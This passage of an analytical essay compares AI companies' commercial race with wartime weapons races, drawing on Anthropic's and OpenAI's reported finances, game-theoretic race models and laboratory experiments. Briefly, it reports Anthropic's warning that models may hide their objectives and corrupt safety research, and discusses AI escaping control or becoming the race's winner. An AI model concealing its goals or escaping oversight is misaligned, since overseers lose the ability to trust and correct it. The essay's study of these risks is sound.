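In Caskey and Ozel's study, the link between meeting forecasts and injuring workers was weaker where a company's insurance premiums responded more to injury claims and where unions were stronger. Investor pressure seems to do less damage when a company faces prompt consequences for carelessness.

### Which of these features AI has

AI companies have repeat customers who can move to a rival if a model leaks data or gives bad advice, so the companies have good reason to fix failures that customers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models a market in which one developer sells an AI model to several competing firms. In that market, competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may spend too little because its customers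 keep part of the benefit. The paper covers smaller failures, such as toxic or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

The conditions that helped at nuclear plants are mostly missing for the most serious dangers of AI. A customer can't easily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Companies also use new models internally before selling them, and an accident at that stage might harm people who aren't customers. No American regulator can yet stop a frontier AI company the way the nuclear regulator can stop a reactor.

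Insurance is unlikely to fill this gap soon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers can raise premiums after a series of workplace injuries because they have many past claims to learn from, but they have little basis for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened and may refuse to cover it.

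AI companies therefore resemble nuclear operators when failures interrupt their service, and factories short of cash when the benefits of safety work are slow and hard to see. The effects measured in factories were moderate, around a tenth or less. They suggest that financial pressure usually makes managers somewhat less careful rather than reckless, though they are not a forecast for AI.

### Anthropic's accounts

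Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The company had taken in $11.6 billion the quarter before, and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Price reductions and discounts alone cost the company about $600 million in revenue.

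Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, which turned a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. Anthropic mainly blamed computing power that it had rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. The expenses also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without them, the company would have made an operating profit. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge recorded because Anthropic's convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares, had become more valuable.

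Anthropic could afford to hold a model back for two months. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years without selling anything. Cohn and Wardlaw's results would suggest that such a company has more room to spend on safety than a poorer one.

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money. The long contracts should make each unit of computing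 cheaper, but they make it harder for Anthropic to slow down later.

On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if buyers expect much more growth. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported a first-day high of almost $115 and a price of around $95 that afternoon. If an accident lowered the share price by 1%, as fatal crashes did for airlines on average, the drop would hardly be noticeable among swings of that size.

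Public shareholders have little formal control over Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance their financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Outside investors therefore can't easily dismiss an executive who delays a release. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive for Anthropic and lower the value of its employees' shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might have paid less from the start because of the duty to humanity, but there is little sign of this in the demand for shares.

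### What Anthropic told investors about danger

American law requires a company to tell buyers of its shares what could go wrong. According to Nolan, Anthropic spent about 94 pages of a roughly 300-page filing on these risks, and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could corrupt that work. It also warned that it might become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives.

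The 1943 memorandum on Hanford was equally frank but was kept secret, whereas Anthropic published its account before it sold any shares to the public. In this case, investors' need for information led to earlier disclosure than wartime practice would suggest.

The information was written for investors, however, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote very little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. Lawyers also draft such warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of what its executives fear or would do about it.

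### OpenAI's reported results

OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, and its figures come from reporters who saw or heard about what it told investors. Its third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. Its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). OpenAI lost about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 the quarter before. The operating loss excludes $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the Wall Street Journal. Including it would bring the loss to about $13.5 billion.

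The two companies' revenue figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counts everything that cloud companies earn by selling its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some cloud companies' sales of its models, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) points out. This helps explain why OpenAI's reported annualized revenue fell from about $70 billion to about $50 billion in October. An operating loss also isn't the same as cash spent, so these results don't show how soon OpenAI would run out of money.

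OpenAI depends on outside money more than Anthropic does. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports the Wall Street Journal's judgement that OpenAI is still far from profitable. The need for revenue has already changed one of its policies, though not one about safety. Altman once called advertising in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a last resort, but OpenAI began showing adverts in February 2026. By August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, only roughly 2% of its revenue.

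Anthropic and OpenAI have also competed for the same investors. When Anthropic first filed to go public, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts argued the first company to list might win decisively, because investors might not want two huge AI offerings at once. OpenAI has since put off any listing until 2027.

None of these figures separates spending on safety from other costs. They show a cause of investor pressure at both companies, though in different forms. OpenAI needs money to cover its losses, while Anthropic has money but has made promises that depend on growth. The accounts don't show whether either company has shortened its testing or weakened its safety rules as a result.

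### Tooze's argument about the stock market

The historian Adam Tooze thinks that finance makes AI harder to stop than the bomb was. In October 2026 he wrote in his newsletter Chartbook that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Tooze credits the point to a colleague on X and reproduces a post by Esteban Actis. Actis wrote that stopping the AI boom would bring down the American economy, and that nobody therefore has any incentive to slow down.

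Tooze is right about the Manhattan Project. Investors could not have reacted to its cancellation because they didn't know it existed, and DuPont's shareholders had only a one-dollar fee at stake. But officials worried about having to justify the spending, as Byrnes's warning to Roosevelt showed, so the project was politically hard to stop even though it had no share price.

Later weapons programmes were closer to today's AI competition. In a Financial Times column from the same month, also published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), Tooze cites an estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s prices, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would continue. Commercial pressure to keep racing is therefore older than AI. In his view, AI is new in that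 it grew out of private business and now depends on Wall Street, whereas the bomb was a government project from the start.

New Left Review's *After AI* observes that all but one of the world's ten largest companies have a stake in AI's future, and that the American ones together are worth well over half of what the US economy produces in a year. A sharp fall in their shares would hurt savers and pension funds, and cancelling data centres would leave less work for builders and suppliers.

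But much of these companies' value comes from advertising, phones, online shopping and ordinary cloud services, which would continue. If governments barred companies only from training more powerful models, the companies could still sell their existing ones, which earned all of Anthropic's $17 billion. The losses would fall mainly on investors who had paid for future growth and on owners of half-finished data centres. A crash in share prices would not necessarily bring down the whole economy. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value, but the recession that followed was short and mild.

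Tooze's argument works better as a claim about politics. An official who merely suspects that a pause would cause a crash has a reason not to order the pause, and nobody had to consider that risk in 1945. The argument also applies mostly to sudden action. A slowdown announced well ahead would give investors time to adjust, although share prices would fall as soon as investors believed the announcement.

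Actis's stronger claim, that there is no incentive to brake, doesn't fit the public record. Tooze himself notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulating the pace of AI, and that people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position. They could want both, because a rule that slowed everyone might suit a leading company very well. That is a reason to expect some support for such a rule from inside the industry.

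### Investors as a brake

Investors could also slow the race by withdrawing their money. No private person had that power over the Manhattan Project. OpenAI would have to cut spending if nobody financed its losses, and Anthropic could not honour all its commitments without rapid growth or new funding.

So far investors have mostly done the opposite. They bought Anthropic's shares in record amounts, despite worries about an AI bubble and less than a month after the company had warned them about risks to humanity. The banks that arranged the sale collected $550 million in fees, according to In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket*, so they had good reason to encourage further investment.

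Investors would also withdraw for the wrong reasons and at an unpredictable time. They leave when they expect losses, and a dangerous model can be very profitable. They might leave after a serious accident, as they sold shares in airlines that were to blame for crashes, but the harm would already have happened. Companies that depend on outside money would have to stop first, even if they had been careful, while Google can pay for much of its AI work from its other businesses.

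The worst effect of a funding crisis might be on safety. In Cohn and Wardlaw's study, companies had more injuries after they lost cash, and safety work at an AI company is as slow to show benefits and as hard to value as workplace safety measures are. A crisis could lead AI companies to train fewer powerful models but take less care with the ones they still release.

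## Mathematical models of racing states and racing firms

Researchers can use a mathematical model to isolate one difference between war and commerce, which they can't do with injury records and company accounts. They specify what each competitor wants, change a single feature, such as how bad it is to lose, and work out how the competitors' best choices change. Because the results follow from the assumptions, models are useful for finding which differences could matter and in which direction, but much less useful for judging how large the effects are in real companies.

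### How bad it is to lose

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later modellers still start from it. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

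A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Countries at war would be near 1. Companies would usually be lower, because a company that comes second keeps many of its customers and staff. Enmity may have been below 1 even in the war against Germany, if Compton meant it when he said that Nazi rule would be better than the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

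Suppose two teams have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth e if the AI is safe, which has probability s, so the team gains 0.01 × s × e. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the probability of disaster by 0.01, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s × e = 0.5.

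At an enmity of 1, both teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's average payoff is 0.25. Complete safety on both sides would double that payoff, but then either team could gain by reducing its safety slightly. In this case, halving the enmity to 0.5 leads both teams to choose complete safety, which eliminates disasters. This is the best theoretical support for thinking that a commercial race would be safer than a military one.

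### More teams, and knowing where rivals stand

That support weakens as more teams join. With n teams, an enmity of e and the same range of capabilities, the safety level is 1 ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams therefore lowers safety as much as doubling the enmity. Four teams at an enmity of 0.5 face the same 50% risk as two teams at an enmity of 1, and a fifth team raises the risk to 60%. The Allies feared one rival in the race for the bomb, whereas each frontier AI company has several.

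Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

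| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. If two teams know that they are exactly level, neither takes any precautions at any enmity above 0. Low enmity protects much less when competitors know that they are close, and companies that can try each other's models often know this.

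The same formula implies that a team that learns it is far ahead can take every safety precaution and still win. The model therefore can't explain why the bomb project kept its pace after the Allies learned how far behind Germany was, because it leaves out deadlines, sunk costs and curiosity.

A safety warning can also reveal a company's progress to its rivals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a company that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can publish it. If it does, defenders protect themselves, but a competitor may infer that the company has made an advance and speed up. In the model, the companies with the most valuable leads lose most from being chased, so they stay silent more often. Ding's example is Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Public records can't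 establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans.

This gives companies a commercial reason to disclose late, even without military secrecy. Ding also found that if a company's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even when they speed up a rival. Paying companies to publish warnings can change this result, because a company might then warn for the money even when the rival's reaction does more harm than the warning prevents.

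### A race for a prize

In the November 2026 model by Gan, three companies race through a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, research on capability and research on safety. The safety share stays at 5%, so the companies choose only how much to spend on capability. At each moment, the rate at which a catastrophe might occur is:

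hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the AI's capability, and h(F) is the danger of having such a system in use. The term k(F) × speed is the extra danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. Delay therefore gives researchers time to learn before each new step, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger from each existing system.

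In this model, a catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a prize, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time. The winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 on the earlier scale, even though no company in the model fears conquest.

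In Gan's model, a company accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard enough, where a hazard of 0.01 is about a 1% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three companies, a reduction of 0.0025 would make up for receiving their money a month later. A racing company needs a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 again makes up for the later money, 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

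The consequences for the speed of development are large:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
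| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the contest alone closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. But the contest and companies' failure to count all the hazard they create strengthen each other's effects, so the contest's share depends on which is removed first. If Gan first makes each company count all its hazard, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. A prize and a danger that companies only partly count are enough to produce a fast race without a war.

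The table's last two rows assume that adding a company doesn't by itself add danger. If each new company brings its own hazard, companies may each race a little less, but in every case Gan calculated, the total risk still rises as the number of companies grows from one to five.

### What Gan assumed

All these numbers come from a scenario that Gan assumed, not from an estimate of how AI will develop. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and the finding that the prize explains most of it follows partly from Gan's assumptions.

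If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that chance to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the contest isn't needed to explain racing at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, though those researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff.

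Delay also helps only if safety research keeps producing results. If it produced none, waiting would only lengthen the exposure to risk, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Under the rule in the table, companies spend so little on capability research that it nearly stops, so the 69-month figure assumes an agreement far stricter than anything governments have proposed.

### Pledges, audits and open publication

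If only one of the three companies in Gan's model slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals still spend 35% of their computing power on capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The careful company removes its own share of the danger, but a disaster at either of the others would still ruin it. A pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by breaking it.

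The White House Accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company still has as much to gain from hurrying. The accord's audits could still save lives if they led companies to do more safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing faster. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be about 4%.

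In Gan's model, companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company would also bear the full hazard of its own research, because that research would advance everyone's systems. Immediate publication is the opposite of the secrecy that Frisch and Peierls recommended in 1940.

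Gan lists reasons to expect less in practice. Companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish would also inform foreign competitors. The model also covers only AI that escapes its developers' control, so it leaves out people who might use published findings to do harm.

### When competitors can respond

Armstrong's teams and Gan's companies choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits.

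A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. When the hazard above the safety line is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint is impossible.
- If it is between that figure and (1 − g) × α, either racing or restraint can last.
- If it is higher still, restraint can last and an endless race can't.

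With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.7, two firms will keep pace with safety research if each expects restraint from the other, but will race if each expects the other to race. Both would be better off with mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about alone.

A larger β means that each firm's progress hurts the other more, yet it reduces the lower cutoff, so restraint becomes possible at a lower hazard. This happens because firms that mostly take business from each other earn little when both race. Enmity made matters worse in the Armstrong model because teams could not respond to each other, whereas here a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same.

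Restraint depends on firms noticing in time when a rival starts to race. If a firm can hide a new system until release, it can race until then and keep its lead. When the hazard is intermediate, restraint collapses if rivals take long enough to find out. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track unreleased systems inside the companies.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studied firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than it would against a rival that was standing still. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. A firm will also never stop if it thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

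Faster detection doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Very fast detection solves this problem.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

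These two models offer the best theoretical reason to think that peacetime competition differs from a wartime race. The Allies could see little of Germany's work and had no reason to trust its government. Under those conditions, the modelled firms race to a ruinous outcome. AI companies release products that competitors can examine, and they can let inspectors in. Whether this is enough to prevent a ruinous race depends on how much they hide before release.

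### Two countries

Two recent models apply similar reasoning to countries and reach opposite conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) compares deploying powerful AI first with letting the other country do so. In the model, a catastrophe would harm both countries equally, whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison.

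Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each country 100, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Deploying first is better than letting the rival do so if the AI is worth more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. But deploying first brings an expected gain only if the AI is worth more than (1 + 0.2 × 100) ÷ 0.8 = 26.25. Between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each country deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If the catastrophe would cost 200, the upper value rises to 51.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without slowing the race.

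In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not attack can expect to survive. The harm from a nuclear war is then a reason only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan's result depends on assuming that if one country waits, the other will deploy, with the same chance of disaster. If both might wait, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison, because waiting could prevent it. Tan acknowledges a RAND study that allows for this. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that mutual restraint can last when the harm from AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the study describes a choice made before the race begins, and that this race is already under way.

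Tan's most troubling result is that a country has more reason to go first if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 75%, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. The five-point difference adds 5 to the value of going first, which is more than the whole cost of deployment. The people who fear disaster most may therefore hurry most if they trust themselves more than their competitors. Some founders of AI companies have given this reason for entering the race, and refugee physicists who feared a German bomb reasoned similarly.

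Tan proposes removing the incentive by making developers liable for the damage or making the winner share the prize. Liability would have to be as large as the catastrophe's combined cost to both countries. No company could pay that, so sharing the prize looks more practical.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues let both countries choose between racing and pausing. Racing improves a country's odds of winning but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning safely, and on how much the winner gains over the loser.

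For a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched countries with low technological uncertainty, the model's formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above about 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Making defeat less harmful therefore makes restraint easier, as it did in the Armstrong model.

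A country with a clear lead may choose to pause, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a ban on developing superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban, but anyone can check the formulas.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

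Much of this disagreement is about which simple game the AI race resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose that building them costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from an unarmed rival. A country that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Building is always the better choice, so both countries build and end up poorer than if neither had.

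In the essay's model of AI, a country that builds alone might also destroy itself. If that risk is high enough, each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. An agreement can then last without punishment if each side can verify what the other is doing.

The chance of catastrophe needed to deter racing depends on how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good victory would be. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The essay was partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence needs a chance of doom "well north of 50%" because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a powerful AI and using it are the same act. By the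 essay's reasoning, the threshold is as high as 50% only for someone who considers human extinction no worse than victory is good.

One reader objected that leaders may value victory more than this suggests, because powerful AI might let them avoid dying of old age. The essay also quotes a more practical objection from Aschenbrenner, who expects any treaty to be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. This verification problem remains even if the race is a stag hunt.

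### The winner may be the AI

The AI researcher Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that the AI race differs from a classic arms race, which one side can win by getting ahead, because the winner may be the AI itself. In that case, hurrying is a losing move even for a selfish competitor. Grace compared the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person starts to run, expecting to run more carefully than someone else would.

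Grace also pointed out that a competitor's interests can differ from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to the companies' researchers and investors. In the Armstrong model, a founder who would lose a fortune could therefore have almost wartime levels of enmity, even if the public had none. Investor pressure could then have some of the same effect as fear of defeat.

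*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) reconciles the claim that there is no race with the fact that companies are plainly hurrying, by separating what people are doing from what would benefit them. In its analogy, several cities are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the other cities' hurry is no evidence that the horses are safe.

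The strongest reply to Grace is that rivals may not believe the danger is real. People act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues assumed that both countries perceive the same danger, leaving differing beliefs for later work. Physicists at Los Alamos who worried about igniting the atmosphere could use a calculation to persuade their colleagues, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Most heads of the leading Western AI companies signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

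A rival who doesn't believe in the danger makes an agreement harder to reach, but that alone is no reason to race. If every competitor's AI system is equally likely to be dangerous, building one first protects nobody. Racing makes the world safer only if the country or company that races is actually more careful than its rival, and each can sincerely believe that about itself.

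## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk-taking

Most mathematical models assume that competitors choose the option with the highest payoff. Experimenters can test how people actually choose by having them race for money. They can also see whether people take risks for money alone, without an enemy or a war.

### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, put them in pairs and had them play a game in which each player was told to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy". They adapted the game from a theoretical model of an AI race in *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019).

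In every round, both players chose at the same time between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

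Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which came at the end of the race and wiped out everything the player had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The loser got no prize but kept the points from each round.

Suppose that a game ends after five rounds. These are the average earnings in points, with the first player's listed first:

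| Moves over five rounds | Maximum risk of 60% | Maximum risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 55 and 55 | 55 and 55 |
| First player Unsafe once, second always Safe | 93.6 and 4.6 | 87.2 and 4.6 |
| Both always Unsafe | 24 and 24 | 6 and 6 |
| First player always Unsafe, second Safe once | 44.2 and 8.6 | 11.0 and 8.6 |

A player who makes one Unsafe move against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the race. In the 60% version, that move carries a 12% chance of a setback, because one move in five is Unsafe, but the winner still averages 93.6 points, compared with 55 if both players always choose Safe. If both always choose Unsafe, they average 24 points each. Neither would gain by switching one move to Safe, because that player would lose the race and finish with 8.6 points.

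In the 90% version, a player facing an opponent who always chooses Unsafe does better by finishing half a step behind than by tying. This is an oddity of the game, since an AI company that came second would still suffer from a disaster the winner caused.

### What the players chose

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced.

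The researchers then added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The modest difference between versions may not be a response to the lower risk, because the researchers ran them months apart with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and the pairing of players.

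After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Their findings are exploratory, so a new experiment would need to confirm them. Most clearly, players tended to copy their opponents. The odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had done so in the previous round. But in a regression that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

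The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was only just significant, and only when the analysis included each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, the relationship was weak and ran in the opposite direction. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of habit, because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

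People therefore took the risky option more than half the time, even though they faced no enemy and could gain only a few pounds. But the experiment can't show how much competition contributed to this, because everyone had an opponent and Unsafe moves earned more points in every round anyway.

### Falling behind in other experiments

Economists have studied races in the laboratory for decades, mostly as patent contests in which players pay for research and the winner takes a prize. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested a theory predicting that leaders invest more than followers. Leaders did so only when the followers were far behind, and the theory received only limited support overall.

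In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie had pairs of players choose no, low or high effort each round until someone reached a target. Players worked hardest when level, less hard when ahead and least hard when behind. This seems to contradict the idea that followers take desperate measures, but the costs differed from those in Fernández Domingos and Han's game. A follower in the patent race had to pay for more effort and could save money by giving up. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, the faster move also earned more in the round, so a follower had little reason to slow down.

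AI companies can try to catch up by spending more or by skipping precautions. Buying more computing power is expensive, so a company that is far behind might decide against it. Shortening the tests on a finished model saves time and money. If the experimental results apply to AI companies, falling behind is more likely to reduce safety when a company can catch up by skipping precautions than when it has to spend more.

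Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players who started level cooperated more often than those who started with one ahead, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. An agreement among AI companies to slow down might likewise be hardest to maintain when the companies believe they are close to the prize.

The players in most of these studies were students or people recruited online, and professionals may behave differently. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) compared the investment decisions of 657 finance professionals and 432 students. When pay depended on beating others, both groups took more risks. When the experimenters ranked people but didn't tie pay to rank, only the professionals who were doing badly took more risks. Executives who care about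 their standing may therefore respond to a race more strongly than people recruited online, although finance professionals are only a rough substitute for executives.

### Language models in the same race

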